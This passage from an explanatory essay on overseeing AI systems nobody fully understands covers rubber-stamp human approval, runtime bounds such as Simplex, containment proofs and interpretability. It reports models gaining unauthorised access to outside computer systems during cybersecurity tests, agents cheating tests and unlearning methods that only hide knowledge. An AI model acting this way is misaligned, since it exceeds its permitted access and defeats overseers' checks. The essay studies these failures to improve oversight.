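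The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The review's reasoning matters more here than its verdict. If a system has done no harm mainly because it lacked the ability, its record stops being good evidence of safety once the system becomes more capable.

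### The person in the loop

Many rules and guidelines call for a person to approve a system's actions before they take effect. Liu and Xu, for example, would let AI handle routine, low-risk work alone, require human supervision at moderate risk, and reserve the final decision for people in high-risk work such as robotic surgery. This makes a system safer only if the person examines what they approve.

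*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws on decades of research into automation to explain why people often don't monitor AI agents effectively. The user must judge whether each of the agent's steps is correct and safe while trying to get a job done. The agent asks for permission so often that the user stops paying close attention to what they approve. It also produces long plans, messages and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, especially if they see it before forming their own view.

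Experienced programmers cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. A reviewer who relied on the tests alone would have approved the cheats in Vaid's experiments.

Hasty approvals can also make the record of an agent's performance unreliable. Companies often count users' approvals as a sign that an agent is working well, and may train later versions on them. If the users are tired, this training rewards confident summaries that are easy to skim, whether or not the agent's actions were right. A rising approval rate could then mean either that the agent has improved or that its reviewers have stopped checking. Mitchell and colleagues add that long use of automation weakens the skills that checking requires.

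Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies. Reviewers could write down their own judgement before they see the agent's, approve only the decisions that really need a person, take enforced breaks, and have no stake in the outcome. Organisations could also plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the reviewers catch. This last remedy is attractive because it measures how well reviewers perform, though the rule of 3/n applies here as well. A reviewer who catches all of 300 planted errors probably misses fewer than 1 per cent, but only of errors like the planted ones. Mitchell and colleagues also admit that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

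One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, which means following a plan while the agent carries it out. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn. Their position paper gives good reason not to assume that a human check works, but it relies on studies of other tools and on users' own accounts, and it includes no experiment on how often reviewers let a harmful action through.

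### Which failures can monitoring catch?

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, staff preparing material for METR came across transcripts of runs with internet access that this search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

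The search succeeded without anyone having to explain how the models had reached their decisions, because a connection to the internet leaves addresses in a log, where a simple program can find them. But the search came about seven months too late to prevent the fourth incident. Four in 481 million is also a misleading failure rate, since most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access and the models in those runs probably had no opportunity to do the same thing.

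Monitoring without understanding works well for failures that are frequent enough to show up, recognisable, and individually mild enough to leave time to respond, such as a drug's common side effects. 凤凰网 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful for AI, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

Monitoring cannot give much assurance about a failure that must not happen even once. No feasible number of tests would show that Wiener's nuclear machine was safe. Detecting a fault is also of little use if no one can respond in time, as happened on the Iberian grid.

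Monitoring also fails when a wrong result looks like a right one. A doctor eventually learns whether a patient had cancer, but the officials who relied on the Pentagon's war games had no correct answer to compare with the machine's, so they could not have judged its advice even after years of use. When a failure does leave a trace, someone must still know what to look for. Anthropic's staff could search for internet addresses only because they already knew that internet access was the danger.

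## Can fixed limits take the place of understanding?

After major surgery, some patients control their own morphine by pressing a button that makes a pump deliver a dose. Too many doses could kill them, and nobody can verify in advance what a patient in pain will do, so engineers limit the pump. It ignores the button for a set time after each dose. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), the computer scientist Lui Sha gives the pump as an example of a device that has to be safe even though its operator may act unsafely.

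People might control a system that no one understands by setting bounds, which are limits that something outside the system enforces, whatever the system computes. A bound prevents certain outcomes, while monitoring by itself only reveals trouble. If the bound holds, nobody needs to predict what the system will do inside it.

### Using simplicity to control complexity

Sha had set out the general method in 2001, in an article called "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". He later explained it with the task of sorting a list. Suppose that programmers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct, but cannot prove this for a fast, complicated one. They can still use the fast program safely:

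1. A small verified program lets the fast program rearrange the list, but prevents it from adding, deleting or changing any item.
2. The small program then goes through the result once to check that every item is in order.
3. If the result is out of order, or the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the list.

The user gets a correctly sorted list no matter what the fast program does. Sha says this would be true even if a human did the sorting. At worst, the user waits for the deadline to pass and then for the slow program to finish.

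The method works here because checking a list is much easier than sorting it quickly. Machines that act on the physical world are harder to check, since often nobody can tell whether a particular command to an aircraft or a car is right. Sha's solution is to check whether a simple controller could still keep the system safe after the command, which is easier to determine. A monitor rejects any command that might prevent the simple controller from doing so and allows all others, good or bad.

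Engineers call this design Simplex. An unverified complex controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system, and a simple, verified controller serves as a backup. The recoverable region is the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe, and a switching mechanism hands control to the backup before the system leaves that region. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the backup only has to maintain or restore safety, so it does not need to be able to do the complex controller's job. A related method, shielding, leaves the complex controller in charge but blocks or alters its unsafe commands.

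One early prototype balanced a pole on its end. In *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation that Sha supervised, Crenshaw (2008) reports that developers could load untested control programs while the prototype was running without worrying that the pole would fall. Sha's own example from practice is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses rules developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the older rules can handle.

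### When must the backup act?

Suppose that an unverified program is driving a car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The backup can only brake. It slows the car by 6 m/s every second, and half a second passes between the decision to switch and the moment the brakes take hold. If v is the speed, t the delay and a the braking, the car needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a)

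to stop. The car travels 30 × 0.5 = 15 metres during the delay and 900/12 = 75 metres while braking, so the backup must act at least 90 metres before the obstacle. If the monitor checks the distance ten times a second, the car travels 3 metres between checks. The monitor must then switch at any check that finds the obstacle less than 93 metres away, because by the next check it could be too late.

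Inside that distance, the reasons for the program's behaviour are irrelevant. It may have mistaken the obstacle for a shadow, or someone may have tampered with it so that it aims for the obstacle. The car stops in either case. But the distance depends heavily on things outside the program:

| Speed (m/s) | Braking (m/s²) | Delay (s) | Distance needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 0.5 | 90 |
| 30 | 6 | 1.0 | 105 |
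| 40 | 6 | 0.5 | 153 |
| 30 | 3 (snow) | 0.5 | 165 |

If the engineers set the limit at 90 metres and forgot about snow, the backup would work as designed, but the car would still be moving at about 21 m/s (76 km/h) when it reached the obstacle.

### What people must still understand

The engineers in this example don't need to know how the driving program works, but they do need to know how the car brakes, where the boundary is, whether the backup is reliable and where the car is. Crenshaw worked with a set of model cars that sometimes collided because a camera system misjudged or confused their positions. She changed the system so that it also reported how uncertain each position was, and a car stopped if its position was too uncertain. In trials, the improved system reported the cars correctly at least 99 per cent of the time.

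According to Crenshaw, the design can protect only properties the system can observe, and only against faults its developers have thought of. The early prototype could not have kept the pole upright with a faulty sensor. A broken part can cause similar trouble, because a boundary engineers calculated for good brakes is wrong for worn ones.

The complex program must also be unable to interfere with the backup. This is easy to ensure when the complex component is a patient with a button, but a program may run on the same computer as the software that monitors it. Sha therefore requires proof that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the backup and that the backup will always run on time. Anthropic's tests with unintended internet access showed that people also have to confirm that a limit is actually in place.

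Engineers are still working on the boundary. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, complain that existing methods for designing backups set no deadline for getting a system back on course. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that a safe switching rule can be only as good as the engineers' description of the recoverable region. Simple approximations of that region are quick to compute, but a cautious one may trigger the backup when there is no danger. If that happens often, the simple backup will be in control most of the time, even though the owner paid for a sophisticated controller.

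*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the idea from steering to perception, where a car's software has to recognise what is around it. Perception is a harder case because no equation describes everything that might be lying in a road, whereas a car's stopping distance follows from well-known physics.

Sha's method therefore removes the need to understand one component, as long as people understand the process it acts on. This is very useful for cars and aircraft, whose physics is much simpler than a neural network.

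### Circuit breakers

When nobody has a good enough model of a process to calculate the boundary, people can still choose something measurable that changes before serious damage occurs, and stop the system when it passes a threshold. A household circuit breaker cuts off the current when it gets too high, whether the cause is a faulty kettle or a nail through a cable. The threshold is based on the simple fact that too much current overheats wires.

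Stock exchanges borrowed the name "circuit breaker" for their trading halts. Under US rules, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. Like the five-second pause in Chicago in 2010, these halts can help people who don't yet know what has gone wrong. But the thresholds are conventions, and there is no known market equivalent of the current at which a wire overheats.

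Traders, unlike wires, can also react to the limit itself. On 4 January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading when an index of large companies fell 5 per cent and closed the market at 7 per cent. The rule closed the market that day and again on 7 January, after less than half an hour of trading, and the regulator suspended it that night. Many observers thought that investors had hurried to sell before the market closed. Chinese share prices might have fallen steeply anyway, but the episode suggests that people who set a limit need to consider how those subject to it will respond, a kind of understanding that a fuse does not require.

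### The objection from computability

A more ambitious plan would be to run a program only after checking that it will never do harm. Computability theory, the study of which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve, shows that this plan has a limit.

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will ever finish when it runs on a given input. Running the program may not settle this, because a program that is still running after a year might finish the next day. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer correctly for every program and every input. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. If the prediction is that the program will finish, it runs forever, and if the prediction is that it will run forever, it finishes. The procedure is wrong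 either way, so it cannot exist.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost every question about what programs do. No procedure can tell, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as ever giving the answer 7. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it has more than a thousand lines, which anyone can check by counting. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof, which attaches a program with the property to the end of a program that may never finish. The combined program has the property only if the first part finishes, so a test for the property would also solve the halting problem.

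Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used the same construction for harm. They were concerned with superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. The proof, which Alfonseca and colleagues had first circulated in 2016, goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a procedure called Harm can tell, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people.
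2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can do no damage. If T finishes, HaltHarm then does something that harms people.
3. HaltHarm harms people if T finishes on I, and otherwise does not.
4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T finishes. This would work for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible. So Harm cannot exist.

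Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, with the state of the world as its input. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. Since no procedure can always determine whether the machine would do harm, they conclude that nobody can guarantee containment.

### What the proof leaves open

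The proof in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* is correct, but it rules out less than the title suggests. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, argues that the proof does not rule out practical work on making AI safe.

The theorem is about a single procedure that works for every program, so it does not imply that any particular program is impossible to check. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, but accepts that they can verify a program that plays noughts and crosses from its source code. Enough work can resolve even hard cases. Alfonseca and colleagues used the example of "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. No procedure can identify all of them, and in 2016 about 40 programs with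 only five internal states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online group of amateurs and researchers settled all the remaining five-state cases and confirmed, with a computer-checked proof, that the longest run of any five-state program that stops is 47,176,870 steps. That record had stood since 1989, which shows how much effort it can take to analyse even very small programs.

A checker may also refuse any program it cannot verify. Turing's argument rules out a checker that always answers and is never wrong, but not one that sometimes answers "don't know", if people treat that answer as a no. Such a checker would refuse some harmless programs, so it doesn't meet Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment, which requires every harmless program to run. Most people would gladly accept those unnecessary refusals for a program that controls a reactor.

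Sha's design avoids the problem in another way, because it doesn't require predicting what the complex program will do. The sorting system uses a timer, so it works whether or not the fast program finishes. The car's monitor calculates only where the next command would leave the car, which doesn't require analyzing the driving program.

Engineers can also build systems so that people can check them. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard of behaviour. But they point out that engineers can build an endless range of models that do meet it by combining operations already proved safe. They would also require every model to stop after a finite number of steps. On this view, the guarantee should come from how a system is built rather than be added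 once it is finished.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They acknowledge that engineers verify restricted kinds of program, such as those for train scheduling, but think that these restrictions would make a superintelligence useless. They argue that a machine needs a general programming language, powerful sensors and information about the whole world to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. They may be right, but this is a prediction about which machines will be useful, and their theorem does not support it. A system could reason about a wide range of subjects and still be allowed only a few actions, such as proposing vaccines for people to test.

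Their point about ordinary software can also support either side. They note that nobody can prove that opening an application on a phone won't set off a chain of events that starts a nuclear war, yet people use phones every day without worrying. They doubt that this practical confidence would extend to a superintelligence. Yampolskiy goes further and says that partial safety is worthless when human survival is at stake. But a lower chance of disaster is worth having even when a zero chance is unattainable, and nobody has a guarantee of zero risk for anything else.

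### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, made the most ambitious proposal for AI that people can check. Their 17 authors included the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argued that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in a dangerous system, and that its developers should have to supply a quantitative guarantee. This guarantee has three ingredients:

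- The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier supplies a proof, or at least a limit on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The AI can remain a black box. Finding a proof may be extremely difficult, but a few hundred lines of code can check one, so people could even let an AI they do not trust search for it. Sha's sorting system relies on the same asymmetry. The proposal also includes a backup like his. A self-driving car would follow a ranked set of rules in the conditions its designers had modelled, and software would continually check whether those conditions still held. If they did not, a backup would take over and follow a shorter list of safety rules.

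A proof about a model applies to reality only as far as the model is accurate. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps will do so in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With an ε of one in ten thousand, this lower bound is about 90 per cent over a thousand steps but only 37 per cent over ten thousand. Guarantees over many steps therefore need extremely accurate models.

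Dalrymple and colleagues considered the objection that the world is too complex to model well. One of their replies is that an AI that can carry out elaborate, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world accurately, so good models must be possible. But people might not be able to read those models, and Dalrymple and colleagues want experts to be able to audit them. They admit that it may be impossible to make a model of human behaviour both readable and very accurate. They suggest listing everything a person might do and proving that the system is safe in every case. This is sound but can be very restrictive. For example, a car that had to be safe whatever other drivers did could hardly be driven at all.

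Writing the specification is a more fundamental difficulty, as Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledge. Engineers routinely specify that a robot must not collide with anything, but it is much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Designers can substitute something measurable, such as the number of complaints. But according to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and a capable system might reduce complaints by making them difficult to file. A formal proof would not have revealed the same flaw in Wiener's bottle factory, because the factory was maximising production, as specified.

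Dalrymple and colleagues reply that almost every approach to AI safety has to state somewhere what the system should do. They also list tasks that are fairly easy to specify, such as building a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

The main attempt to put the idea into practice has since changed direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, launched a £59 million programme under David Dalrymple in 2024. He hoped to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks what it does. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, he explained why he had cancelled a plan to fund specialised machine learning. Each of the latest general-purpose models had been more capable than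 he expected, and he now thought that most of the abilities he needed would soon arrive without his help.

ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, reports that the programme also dropped its planned second phase of applications in the physical world. The programme had hoped to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot, but companies had meanwhile made high-risk AI openly available. Nora Ammann then took over as director. In the programme's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, she wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million into tools that help AI agents write and check proofs, and chose cybersecurity as its first application.

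Cybersecurity suits the method because software is a small, well-defined domain. An engineer can state precisely that one program must never read another's memory, and can prove that it never will. Ammann cites an earlier American project in which components with such proofs, among them the operating system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert hackers on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. Physical systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup, much as Sha proposed, are a later goal of her plan.

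The setbacks so far have come from the speed of AI progress and the lack of agreement among governments and companies, and none of them is evidence that the mathematics is wrong. AI is also making proofs easier to find. Ammann observes that trust then comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must examine carefully. Making proofs easier to find therefore does little to help define harm.

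### Somewhere to fall back to

When a limit blocks what a system would have done, something else has to happen instead. The car stops, the pump withholds the dose, or the slow program sorts the list. Each is worse than normal service, but people can accept it for a while. Crenshaw writes that Sha's design depends on such a fallback and is useless unless engineers can divide a task into a minimum that must always continue and extras that would be nice to have.

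An acceptable fallback for one system may be disastrous for another. A car can stop at the side of the road, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land, so the Boeing 777 needs a second controller that can fly it. Stock markets close every evening, so a 15-minute halt does little harm by comparison. An electricity grid must run continuously. In the Iberian blackout, fixed voltage limits protected each generator but together helped to cut off power to two countries.

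Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment implicitly assumes the same condition. Their control procedure disables any program that would harm people, on the assumption that disabling it does no harm. Suppose a country relies on one program to plan its food deliveries, shops hold only a few days' stock, and nobody else can plan the deliveries. If the program begins to make dangerous mistakes, people may suffer whether it runs or stops, so even a perfect detector of harm would leave the operators without a safe choice.

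In Sha's terms, the recoverable region depends on what the backup can do. When the program was new, experienced planners could perhaps have taken over within a day and kept most shops supplied. As they retire or forget how to do the work, the region shrinks, even if no one changes the program or its limits. Eventually there may be no state from which anyone could take over safely.

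## Can understanding catch up with the systems?

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, long before physicists could explain how heat becomes motion. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* compares large language models with those early engines, which people used knowing only that they worked. Scientists who studied the engines eventually developed thermodynamics. If AI follows the same course, people will rely on monitoring and fixed limits while they study the systems, and will come to understand them later.

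Understanding did catch up with the steam engine, but slowly. Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of heat engines in 1824, 112 years after Newcomen's engine, and boilers kept exploding long after that. Engine designs also changed slowly, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months. Wiener wanted people's understanding to keep pace with their machines. A more modest hope is that understanding can start late and still catch up, but that depends on how fast the machines are changing.

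### Studying technology as naturalists study animals

The complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman argued in his book *Overcomplicated* (2016) that people had already built many technologies too complicated for anyone to understand fully. He advised studying them as naturalists study living things, by collecting specimens, describing the odd ones and accepting an incomplete picture, rather than looking for a few laws that explain everything, as physicists typically do. In technology the odd specimens are glitches, which are useful to study because a failure often reveals a connection that nobody noticed while the system worked.

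The system administrator Trey Harris tells a story about a university department that complained to him in the 1990s that it could not send email further than about 500 miles. The department's statisticians had collected data to support this seemingly absurd claim, and Harris's own tests confirmed it. He found that an upgrade had installed an old version of the mail program, which misread its settings and timed out any connection after about three milliseconds, the time light takes to travel about 560 miles. Someone could have read the program's code for weeks without suspecting that it limited how far email could travel.

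Arbesman, in *‘Naches’ for our Machines* (2026), is pleased that AI companies now study language models in a similar way. In a 2025 study, Anthropic traced how a model named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found units inside the model that represented Texas, and when they replaced these with units for California, the model answered Sacramento. But they reported that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

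Arbesman still thinks that human brains face profound limits in understanding some kinds of complexity. He once suggested that people could respond to discoveries they can't follow with *naches*, a Yiddish word for the pride that parents take in their children's achievements, but he now wonders whether that was too glib. Pride may console people who can no longer understand their machines, but it won't help them predict what the machines will do.

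### Looking inside neural networks

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks. Researchers can record every number in a network while it runs, but it is difficult to work out what the numbers mean. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a race between interpretability and the growing abilities of models. He wanted something like a brain scan that could reveal whether a model tended to lie or seek power, and Anthropic aimed to detect most such problems reliably by 2027. He feared that extremely powerful AI might arrive before the scan was ready.

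Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was less hopeful. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, published the following month, he argued that the available methods leave part of a network's activity unexplained and that researchers have no independent record of a model's thoughts to check their explanations against. If they find no sign of deception, they may have missed it. He recommended interpretability as one safeguard among several.

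Much of the difficulty in understanding neural networks seemed to come from their neurons. A neuron is a unit that multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes on a number. Researchers had hoped that each neuron would represent one concept, but they kept finding neurons that responded to unrelated things. A well-known example, in an image-recognition network called InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons uses each neuron for several unrelated concepts.

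Researchers therefore trained additional networks, called sparse autoencoders, to sort the neurons' combined activity into "features" with one meaning each. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how the method raised hopes in 2023 and disappointed people over the next two years. Different teams got different features from the same model. A feature that researchers took to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. In December 2025 Nanda, Lewis Smith and other members of the DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had given up ambitious reverse engineering to work on problems where they could measure progress.

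Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire had helped to propose superposition, but in October 2026 he argued that the field had misread its evidence. He calls his essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a working hypothesis. He re-examined the pictures that activated the cat-and-car neuron and concluded that it detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata also found a neuron in a language model that responded to "pr", to strings of code and to some Bengali. When he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, they were "pr" words too.

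Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and calls each a pole. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open language model, he estimated that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, he had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. *I Can See Everything*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, warns that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable. Cammarata's return to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools gives a fairer comparison. He judged that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, though the increase from 1.7 per cent partly reflects a change in what he counts as one meaning.

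Nanda thinks Cammarata's standard is too loose. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that first detected "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". Cammarata counts this as one job with offshoots. The neuron's history explains the offshoots in hindsight, but someone who knew only about "iy" would not have predicted the last one, and a description broad enough to cover them all may be too vague to support any prediction.

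Other researchers have tested the idea with less reliance on one person's judgement. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as sparse autoencoder features, so explanations that use neurons need not have more parts. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, evaluated descriptions of neurons partly by how well they predict when the neurons fire.

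In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron responds to both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have almost nothing in common, but in both cases the neuron adds the name "John". In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. These results are good evidence that single neurons are easier to understand than most researchers believed in 2025.

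### What does a readable neuron tell anyone?

Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles. If 2 to 4 per cent of the poles remain unexplained, that leaves between 65,000 and 130,000, and nobody can say in advance whether they matter. The neurons also work in combination. Nanda joked to Hindustan Times that a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. The neurons form about 1.3 trillion pairs, and a list of what each neuron does on its own will not show which pairs are important. People understood each trading program in the crash of 2010 much better than anyone understands a neuron, and they still did not foresee the crash.

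Shone and Dunlap found that facts are spread out in this way. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. Cammarata expects the size of a network to help, because each neuron that researchers explain narrows down what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. He therefore thinks understanding a whole network may be easier than searching it for one vague concept such as deception. He calls the hope that this might be most of what people need "highly speculative".

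Partial understanding is already useful. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Neurons were more valuable for finding things that nobody had labelled. They helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours that further training had given a model. They also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods in the study, which train a model to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking, appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A tester who saw only the model's wrong answers could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

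Anthropic's main interpretability team has nevertheless adopted less ambitious goals. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work, but now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team needs to find out why models have misbehaved and to detect reasoning that they no longer write down. Lindsey attributes the change to urgency, so it is not evidence that full understanding is impossible. But the team's timetable now depends on the models, and researchers who wanted to reach a full understanding have had to set that work aside to investigate incidents.

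### Proofs that people understood afterwards

AI systems now prove theorems that people could not, which makes mathematics a good place to see whether understanding can follow an AI's work.

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps, and computer scientists had long assumed that no method could bring the exponent below 2. They made a similar assumption, with an exponent of 3, about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. In October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. On a list of a million numbers, the new 3SUM method would save only about 1 per cent of the steps, even if it had no overheads. The result matters because researchers had relied on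 the two assumptions to argue that many other problems have no fast solution.

Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof. She and Alman then simplified and strengthened it. This is strong evidence that they understood it, because strengthening a proof requires changing the argument and knowing which parts will still hold.

The second case is a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much quantum computers can gain on certain problems. The startup Physical Superintelligence produced it in early November. The Quantum Insider reported that the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Lean, a program that checks proofs, certified it first. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers who posed the conjecture, said human experts then went through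 the proof and understood it.

Lean verifies that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A person who understands the proof can also say why the theorem is true, which idea matters most and where else it might apply. A proof can pass Lean's check without anyone understanding it. *AI #196*, another of Mowshowitz's posts, reports that Anthropic used its model Claude to cut the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. Lean could check either version, but a person reading a thousand lines each working day would need about 70 years for the long one and less than four months for the short one.

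About twenty years ago, in *The End of Insight*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz worried that people would increasingly find out what is true without learning why. The results of 2026 are mixed evidence. AI proved the theorems before people understood them, but in two cases experts understood the proofs within weeks, and AI did much of the work of shortening the third. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* warns of a different danger, that useful discoveries might be lost because machines produce more science than any human institution can read. Experts studied these proofs quickly because the problems were important to them, and few people will give the same attention to each of thousands of later results.

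Proofs also have a great advantage over most of the systems that people depend on, because a theorem's statement specifies exactly what the proof must establish, and mathematicians agreed on it beforehand. Someone who couldn't follow a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could still understand the hypothesis and rely on Lean to check the proof. There is no comparable statement of what a country's economy, courts or hospitals should do. People disagree about it, change their minds, and often discover what they wanted only when a system gives them something else. So when an AI recommends a change in how hospitals admit patients, there may be no theorem to check. A proof also doesn't change while people study it, and it harms no one in the meantime.

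### Programs that outgrow their readers

Software falls in between. Programmers can state exactly what some programs must do, but the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought no document could contain everything they need to know to maintain one. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the real product of programming is a theory in the programmers' minds. Someone who has the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the outside world and why it is the way it is, and can see how to fit a new requirement into the existing design.

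Naur's main evidence was a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a machine. One group wrote it, and a second group set out to extend it to a slightly larger language. Although the second group had the full text of the program, extensive documentation and personal advice from the first group, in several important cases it proposed patches that would have spoiled the design. The first group saw this at once and found simple solutions within the existing structure. Years later, after other programmers had worked on the compiler without the first group's help, Naur reported that the original structure was still visible but that many additions had made it ineffective.

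He concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running, and that nobody can rebuild the theory from documents alone. This is a stronger version of Weizenbaum's worry about programmers who leave. One or two cases cannot show that rebuilding it is always impossible, and programmers do sometimes learn old systems well enough to change them, as IBM's did. But the cases do show that people can have the complete text of a program without understanding it. Storey's students were in a similar position after eight weeks.

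AI now writes code much faster than people can form theories about it. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in a securities filing, as described by Infobae, that Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Suppose that engineers read all of their code in 2024 and that they can still read only the same amount. Then they could now read

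1/45 ≈ 2.2 per cent

of it. If AI tools let them read five times as fast, they could cover 11 per cent. Both figures are illustrations, since engineers probably did not read everything in 2024, and a line of AI-written code may take more or less effort than a line from a colleague.

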